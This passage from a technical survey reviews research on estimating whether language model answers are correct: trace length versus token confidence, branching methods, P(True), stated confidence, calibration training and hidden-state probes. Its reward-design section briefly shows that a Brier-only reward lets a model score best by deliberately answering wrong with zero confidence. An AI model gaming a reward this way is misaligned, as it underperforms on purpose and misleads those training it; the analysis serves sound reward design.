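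Other groups found small effects with fewer samples or on other tasks. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 traces per question, DeepConf-style scores barely changed the majority vote unless the filter kept only a tenth of the traces. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% success for the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% for plain voting on tasks where a model operates websites. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses the change in confidence along a trace, which beat plain voting by 5.4% on average and beat tail confidence with the 10% filter by 1.7%.

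### How much of the score is length

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones, so a score that tracks length will appear to track correctness. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, although the two groups' lengths overlapped heavily.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's score merely reflects the length of a trace. The study used 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. It sampled 16 traces per problem, 8,000 in all, from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Mallappa computed AUROC within each problem to control for difficulty. To remove the effect of length, the study fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of length, then ranked traces by the difference between their actual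 and predicted scores.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Shortness predicted whether an answer was correct better than the confidence score did on MATH500, and about equally well on GSM8K. After controlling for length, the confidence score was no better than guessing on either benchmark. The 95% intervals were 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K, so the score may still carry a weak signal, particularly on MATH500.

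A longer trace tends to have a lower minimum window average because token confidence drifts slowly. If confidence varied independently from one token to the next, with a standard deviation of 4.5, averages over 2,048 tokens would have a standard deviation of only 4.5/√2048, or about 0.1. The minimum would then be nearly the same in long and short traces. But real token confidence stays somewhat high or low over long stretches, and averaging over a window does not remove these swings. A longer trace passes through more of them and reaches a lower minimum, just as the coldest month in fifty years of weather records is usually colder than the coldest in five, even if the climate hasn't changed.

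Mallappa checked this within individual traces. As a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the confidence values, which destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. An artificial signal with the same mix of slow and fast swings but random timing fell by 1.10, so drift alone could explain the observed fall. Differences in correctness can't explain the link between length and the lowest-window score, because the two had a rank correlation of −0.50 even among correct MATH500 traces alone. In those traces, the correlation between length and average confidence was only −0.08.

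The audit also examined words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models often write before revisiting a step. Fu and colleagues suggest that sharp drops in confidence around these words disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors. Mallappa found that confidence dropped sharply at these words, by about 1.3 standard deviations on MATH500, and recovered within about 50 tokens. But the drop had the same shape in right and wrong traces, and wrong traces contained only slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8), so a single drop is poor evidence that a trace is failing.

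Confidence did not help Mallappa save tokens either. On MATH500, with half the tokens of a full vote, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, and the best rule for stopping traces early gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the differences were too small to show which method was better.

### What a small model can show about the original claim

Mallappa's traces averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH500 and 2,081 on GSM8K, while the token totals from Fu and colleagues imply averages of roughly 13,000 to 29,000 for the three models in their main comparison. Of Mallappa's answered traces, 44% on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than one window. For those traces, the "lowest window" was just the average over the whole trace, so the audit often tested a simpler score than the one DeepConf uses on long traces.

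The audit also left little room for filtering to improve the vote. On MATH500, plain voting solved 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so even perfect filtering could have gained only one problem in 200. Only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The audit therefore doesn't show that DeepConf fails with large models on hard competitions, and Mallappa doesn't claim this.

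The ablations by Fu and colleagues don't control for trace length. They compare confidence scores only with one another, and slow drift in confidence would lower the minimum in any long trace, whatever the size of the model. Shorter traces also do better on some of the same competitions. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 answers per question with four large reasoning models. For DeepSeek's R1, with 670 billion parameters, the shortest trace was right on 83.3% of problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, compared with 78.2% for a random trace and 58.9% for the longest. For most of the models, a majority vote among the first three traces to finish was more accurate than a vote among all of them, and it took up to 33% less time.

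Tail confidence did as well as the lowest-window score in the larger experiments, which suggests that DeepConf measures more than the effect of taking a minimum. Tail confidence always covers the last 2,048 tokens, so a longer trace does not give it more chances to find a low window. It could still depend on length in other ways. Computing AUROC on the original traces with the effect of length removed would help settle the question.

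Length is also a usable signal on its own. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten datasets in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. For OpenThinker2-32B, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for sequence probability. It still worked among questions of similar rated difficulty, so it does more than identify hard questions. It worked less well on questions that the models mostly got wrong.

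Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only after a model has been trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) contradicts this. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, and the average was almost the same with and without reasoning training. On benchmarks other than the one it was fitted to, however, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, the largest drop of any signal tested. A length cutoff chosen on algebra problems may therefore be useless for questions about medicine.

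### Branching where confidence drops

Confidence can also guide the choice between alternative reasoning steps. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) samples several versions of each step and continues from the one with the highest self-certainty. With similar numbers of tokens, this equalled or beat majority voting in several of its tests. Sampling alternatives at every step is wasteful when most steps are easy, so *DeepLook* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples them only after confidence drops.

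DeepLook generates the main trace in segments of 512 tokens and averages DeepConf's token confidence over each one. It compares each segment with the trace's recent history, since some models and problems produce lower confidence throughout. It branches when a segment's average is in the lowest 10% of the last eight, which in practice means the lowest of the eight. DeepLook discards that segment and samples up to 64 replacements. It extends each replacement by another 512 tokens and ranks them by their average confidence over that extension. The highest-ranked one becomes the new main trace. The model also completes a few of the others, and DeepLook chooses the answer by a vote over all the finished traces. By default, it branches at most twice per problem.

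Yang and colleagues ran four open models on the four competitions that DeepConf used. DeepLook matched or beat the accuracy of DeepConf's aggressive version in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and competition, while generating 87.3% fewer tokens on average. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so DeepLook's benefit is that it uses far fewer tokens for about the same accuracy.

It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from finding the right place to branch. On AIME 2024 with DeepSeek-8B, DeepLook used about as many tokens as 17 complete traces, but the main comparison is with methods allowed up to 512. A plain vote among 17 traces would be a closer match, and that kind of baseline did best in Mallappa's audit. On HMMT 2025, branching at the trigger and continuing from a random replacement added only 0.1 points to DeepSeek-8B's accuracy and 4.9 points to Qwen3-32B's.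 The ranking and the final vote therefore contributed much of the improvement for DeepSeek-8B.

The trigger may also fire more often in longer traces, whether or not they contain errors. If segment scores varied at random, one segment in eight would be the lowest of the last eight, even in a sound trace. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B's wrong traces averaged 11.6 low-confidence segments and its right traces 5.7. The wrong traces may have had more only because they were longer, and these counts alone don't show whether the rate per segment also differed.

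The advantage disappeared on science questions that depend on knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepLook scored 64.6% to DeepConf's 71.7% with DeepSeek-8B, and 72.7% to DeepConf's 73.0% with Qwen3-32B. A false fact can lead to a fluent continuation that is consistent with it and receives a high confidence score, and in that case looking further ahead doesn't help.

### Confident traces with poor reasoning

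Selecting by confidence can also favour traces whose answers are right but whose reasoning is poor, which matters when someone will read or reuse the reasoning. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the traces that a model is most confident in. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks, and defined a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rated a sample of each model's most confident 10% of traces for consistency, logical flow, usefulness and factual grounding. It was given the correct answers, so the score is a way to evaluate models on questions with known answers, not to check new answers.

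Narrowing the selection from the most confident half of traces to the most confident tenth raised the quality score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 85.7 to 88.5 out of 100, but lowered it for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning from 81.5 to 69.7. The drop did not show up in accuracy, since 79.3% of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident answers were correct, compared with 77.1% for the other model. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces contained a short solution followed by repeated text. The repetition made the traces worse to read, but it raised token confidence because it was easy to predict.

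Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the Filtered Reasoning Score had a correlation of 0.49 with the gain in reasoning quality from choosing the most confident trace instead of a random one. The correlation fell to 0.37 when a different model rated the gain. Some correlation is expected, since both the score and the gain depend on the quality of highly confident traces. The score is a reasonable way to check whether selection by confidence suits a particular model, but it explains only part of the difference between models.

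### What closed interfaces withhold

All the confidence scores above require token probabilities, and some require control over generation as well:

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Sum or average log-probability | The probability of each written token |
| Margin | The two highest probabilities at each position |
| Entropy or self-certainty | The whole distribution at each position |
| DeepConf | The top candidates' probabilities, and a way to stop a trace early if saving tokens |
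| DeepLook | The top candidates' probabilities and a way to restart from an earlier point |
| Trace length | The trace or its token count |
| Counts of hesitation words | The text of the trace |

Anyone running an open model can get all of these. *SELFDOUBT* notes that commercial interfaces to reasoning models provide neither logits nor the probabilities of reasoning tokens, so their users can't compute the first five rows for the trace. Users who can still read the trace can count words in it. Devic and colleagues found that counting a single word, usually "maybe", had an average AUROC of 0.724 for OpenThinker2-32B, almost the same as length. They picked the best word for each dataset using the correct answers, so a word chosen in advance may do worse. *SELFDOUBT* compares expressions of doubt with signs that the model went back and checked its work, since a "maybe" followed by a check is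 less worrying than one left unresolved. If the interface also hides the trace, users can get only its length, provided the interface reports how many tokens the model used.

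## Asking the model whether its answer is right

A user can ask a model how sure it is of its answer even when the interface hides the token probabilities and the reasoning trace. The model may reply with a number, such as "80%", or a phrase, such as "I think", and both are called *verbal confidence*. If the interface returns token probabilities, the user can instead ask the model whether the answer is true or false and read the probability it assigns to "True", which is called *P(True)*.

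### How to calculate P(True)

After the model has answered, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and stops where the next token should be "True" or "False". The model doesn't have to write anything, because the next-token distribution at that point already contains the verdict. Most vocabularies have several tokens for each word (with a leading space, without one, in capitals), so the calculation adds them up:

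P(True) = total for "True" / (total for "True" + total for "False")

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 with a leading space, 0.20 without one and 0.04 in capitals. It gives "False" 0.32 with a leading space and 0.04 without, and the remaining 0.10 goes to unrelated tokens. The totals are 0.54 for "True" and 0.36 for "False", so P(True) is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. Counting only the tokens with a leading space would give 0.30/0.62, or 0.48, making "False" look more likely.

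The method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that Anthropic's larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and that P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended questions. Models judged an answer better when they first saw many of their own sampled answers. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

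### What the extra question adds

P(True) requires a second pass through the model, so it is only worth using if it beats the scores already available from the first. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares them on five small open models and two multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a popular misconception.

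Instead of having the models write answers, Phalod calculated the log-probability of each option as a continuation of the question and took the option with the highest average per token as the model's answer. A softmax over the options' averages gave a baseline confidence, and Phalod then used P(True) to score the same answer. Another baseline used the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average, both to choose an answer and to score it. The table gives AUROC for each.

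| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

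P(True)'s best result is with Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, where it scores 0.886 and the average scores 0.555. But 0.555 is close to guessing, and almost any working signal would look good beside it. P(True) gains 0.33 over the average but only 0.13 over the sum, which needs no second prompt. On TruthfulQA, P(True) beats the average for Qwen-7B but loses to the sum, so a comparison with the average alone would have favored P(True) for this model on both benchmarks.

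The sum often picks a different option, so comparing it with P(True) isn't quite like for like. Error rates show what a user would see. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the ARC questions, 27.1% of its answers were wrong with P(True) and 23.5% with the sum. When it answered only half, 12.1% were wrong with P(True) and 14.8% with the sum. P(True) was therefore better for a cautious system and worse for one that answers most questions. Some of the sum's advantage may come from choosing better answers, but Phalod didn't test P(True) on those answers.

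TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get a higher P(True) than right ones, so a system that relied on P(True) would have tended to keep the wrong ones. The weak results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are harder to interpret because the model was trained to write long reasoning traces, but the test took its verdict from a single token with no reasoning before it. The model also got only 28% of the ARC questions right, about what guessing among four options would give.

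On TruthfulQA, wording the prompt as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. On ARC-Challenge, the same rewording changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.026. Better ranking did not bring better calibration. For Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, expected calibration error was 0.123 with the average and 0.351 with P(True). Temperature scaling might reduce P(True)'s error, but Phalod tried it only on the average.

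### Numbers and hedges

A model can be asked to state its confidence as a number through any interface. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks four-option questions and requests an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 corresponds to a random guess. It scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. A model that always reports 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so it does worse than random guessing at 25% confidence unless it is right more than 81% of the time.

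Whether a model says it knows an answer can depend on how the user asks. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the type of coal that is brown and fibrous, but when the prompt began by asking whether it knew the answer, it said it didn't. In another example, a model said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when the prompt asked whether it knew.

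Another problem is that a model may not use phrases such as "probably" as people do. These phrases could still be informative if the model used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They measured confidence in a sentence as the share of newly sampled responses that did not contradict it, and gave each phrase the average confidence of the sentences containing it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value would be 0.7.

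Within one dataset, these values were fairly stable. The value measured on one part of the data differed from the confidence of sentences in another part by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. Across datasets, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. The values were also close together, so different phrases often expressed nearly the same confidence.

The order of the phrases was more stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of 0.68 or more for most models, but for most of them this depended on Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains. These results measure agreement with the model's other samples,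 not correctness.

### Correcting the stated number from outside

A team without access to a model's internals can still improve the confidence number the model states if it has a set of labelled questions. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Their "P_true" is the number the model states, not the token probability above. For each new question, they found the 20 most similar labelled questions and counted how many the model had got right. A small classifier combined this count with the stated number. A fuller version also used scores from 20 extra sampled answers. The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1.

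| Dataset | Stated number | Extra samples alone | Classifier, no extra samples | Classifier with extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The stated number did better than sampling on the two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, but much worse on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The record on similar questions improved ranking only slightly, so most of the classifier's gain came from the extra samples.

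Calibration was easier to fix. On Natural Questions, temperature scaling alone cut GPT-4.1's expected calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016. On SimpleQA, it reduced the error only from 0.325 to 0.183, while the classifier without extra samples reached 0.088. The classifier has to be retrained for each kind of question, and it needs enough labelled examples that the questions it treats as similar are in fact similar.

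### Training models to state their confidence

Instead of correcting the number afterwards, developers can train the model to state a better one. Reinforcement learning has a model write answers, gives each a reward and changes the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Like benchmarks that count only accuracy, a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

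reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

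Both terms are necessary, and the penalty must have a limit. The table shows expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| What the model does | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer, states 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gives its best answer, states 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −∞ |
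| Gives a deliberately wrong answer, states 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the training rewards compared here, only correctness combined with a Brier penalty gives the highest reward for an honest attempt. Rewarding correctness alone doesn't penalize overconfidence. If the Brier penalty is used alone, the model can do best by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

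Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on maths. The last column shows the average over other kinds of datasets.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
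| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths, with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting helped far less. When the model trained only on correctness had to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained for calibration still had a large error of 0.21 on other datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Other methods were also sometimes better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On maths, a separate classifier trained on labelled answers reached an AUROC of 0.78. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.72, but it was badly calibrated and did less well on other datasets.

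*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same scoring rule without reinforcement learning. It takes the model's probabilities for the confidence levels from 0 to 100 and trains the model on a Brier score computed from that distribution.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, pursue a different goal. They train a model's stated confidence mainly to match the consistency of its own sampled answers, whether or not those answers are right. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of a response. Let F be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the sampled consistency. The model also has to predict F, and the accuracy of that prediction is

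Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

In ordinary reinforcement learning of this type, a response's influence on the weights depends on its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds its group's average. In the new method, part of the advantage comes from matching sampled consistency, and this part is multiplied by 1 + Z only for responses that are above average on it. Suppose three of four sentences match, so F is 0.75, and this part of the advantage is 0.20. If the model predicts 0.75, Z is 1 and the 0.20 becomes 0.40. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the 0.20 becomes 0.35. Separate terms reward correct answers, calibration against correctness and proper formatting.

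The researchers trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, measuring agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the extra factor. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.54 to 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose to 0.83 with the extra factor. Ordinary training helped Qwen on the kind of trivia it trained on but failed on most other tasks, so the extra factor helped this model mainly by making the skill carry over. For comparison, GPT-5 reached 0.61 with a prompt designed for the purpose.

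The resulting numbers show what sampling would have shown, with less computation. Like sampling, they miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples. For Llama, the Brier score against correctness was worse with the extra factor (0.26) than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20).

### Checking and then revising

If a model can judge its answer, it could also use that judgment to fix the answer. In *self-correction*, the model reviews its answer and writes a new one without outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this usually lowered accuracy. After two rounds of review, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school maths, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonsenseQA.

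Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA this way. The questions have five options, so using the key while picking at random among the untried options for two rounds would have reached 87.9%, which means the key could account for nearly all of the gain.

Self-correction can also appear to help because the first prompt was poor. On a constrained writing task, Huang and colleagues moved the full instructions from the review prompt into the first prompt. The first attempt then scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

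Whether revision helps depends on two rates and the starting accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net change as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it breaks. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones. It still lost 1.1 points, because 89.3% of its first answers were right and there were few errors to fix. At those rates, revision pays only below a starting accuracy of about 87%.

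The study covers 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference (Corr2Cause). Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. But Hobelsberger and colleagues got at least 65% from a smaller Llama model on GSM8K, so probably much of the gain made up for poor first answers.

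Newer models do better on tasks where checking is easy. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on problems that included SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the types of puzzle, revision tended to help more where other language models rated the answers as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

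The method uses two or three model responses, but these gains are measured against a single response. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote among the same number of responses would have done as well. Models can also revise too often. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

A separate review may correct fewer errors in models that reason at length, because these models can catch errors while they write. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them within the same response. Even models without training in long reasoning did this. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro solved 97% of the SAT problems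 at the first attempt and all of them after revision. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, its score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, which could be chance.

Results for the open reasoning models in Zhang's study fit the formula. On grade-school maths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at about 80% and gained 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. But about half of Phi's first traces reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing, so its result is weak evidence about revising a complete piece of reasoning.

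The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change introduced more additional errors than they corrected.

A system could instead revise only when signals from the first answer suggest that revision will help. This is harder to predict than whether an answer is doubtful, because a wrong answer may stay wrong after revision. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, using features such as the model's confidence and the format of its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% when the classifier decided which to revise. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy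 from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

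## Reading correctness from hidden states

A model's hidden states contain information that its token probabilities and stated confidence leave out, and some of it may indicate that an answer is wrong. Testers can train a probe to detect such signs in any model whose hidden states they can access. Running the trained probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the hidden states while answering.

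### Building a probe

The tester runs the model on questions with known answers, saves its hidden states and labels each answer right or wrong. The states should all come from the same kind of position. Those at the last token of the question can be used to predict whether the model will answer correctly, while those at tokens inside the answer can be used to check it afterwards. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the states at the exact tokens that carry the answer, such as "Austin" in "It is Austin", and detected errors better than existing methods.

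The tester also has to choose a layer, using questions kept apart from the final test. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for this choice in *No Answer Needed* (2025). Across six open models, early layers did poorly and results levelled off around the middle layers.

Their probe is a difference of means. Let μ₊ be the average hidden state for questions the model got right, μ₋ the average for those it got wrong, and m the point halfway between them:

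direction w = μ₊ − μ₋

score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two right answers have the states (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two wrong ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference w is (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint m is (3.5, 3). A new answer with the state (5, 4) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, so it falls on the side of the right answers. An answer with the state (4, 1) scores (0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −1.3, so it falls on the side of the wrong ones.

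A logistic probe instead learns a weight for each number and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

With weights of (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4.5, the trained probe would give the two new answers an 85% and a 21% probability of being correct. Its direction can differ from the difference of means because it also depends on how widely the states spread and which of their numbers vary together.

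Mistakes in preparing the data can make either probe look better than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) lists several from earlier versions of the same research. In one test on grade-school maths (GSM8K), the text given to the probe could stop where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on the label. Many labels were also wrong because a limit of 224 tokens cut answers off before they were finished. With that limit, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's program could read when the limit was 448 tokens.

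### Predictions before the first word

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA questions, reading the last token of each, and applied it unchanged to other datasets. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a text classifier that received a numerical summary of the question from a separate model. The classifier could learn which topics were hard but had no access to the answering model's internals. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models.

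| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better on the trivia questions it was trained for, but the probe carried over better to the other factual datasets. This suggests that the hidden state contains information about the model's own knowledge as well as the topic. The probe also needed few labeled examples. About 160 gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000.

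The probe did little better than guessing on GSM8K, though it worked on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone aren't the obstacle. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a state read before the first step can't reveal a mistake the model makes later. Probes trained on GSM8K itself gave decent results, so those states do contain some signal, but it lies along a different direction. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, so a score along one gives almost no information about a score along another.

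Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The probe scored these questions lower than those the models answered incorrectly. The training labels counted "I don't know" as wrong, which would explain low scores, but not obviously why they were lower than for other errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also represents confidence.

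Code gives a cleaner test because unit tests can label each answer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct read 444 programming tasks and used a logistic probe on its hidden states to predict whether its first program would pass. Di Cicco repeated this on 50 random splits of the tasks, choosing the layer using only the training data each time. The probe's average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842.

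### Difficulty or correctness

The programming tasks ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not control for their rated difficulty. The probe may therefore have detected the difficulty of the task rather than anything about the program the model was going to write.

If a model's hidden states contain private information about whether its answers are correct, a probe trained on them should predict the model's errors better than a probe trained on another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with probes on hidden states computed from the question and found no such advantage on standard evaluations. They suspect that different models mostly get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge.

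Simple facts about the prompt can also account for much of the signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with baselines that include the question's category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline across all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones, and both differences were within the noise. The paper argues that this is to be expected because a model's hidden states must encode its own decision to refuse but need not encode whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world.

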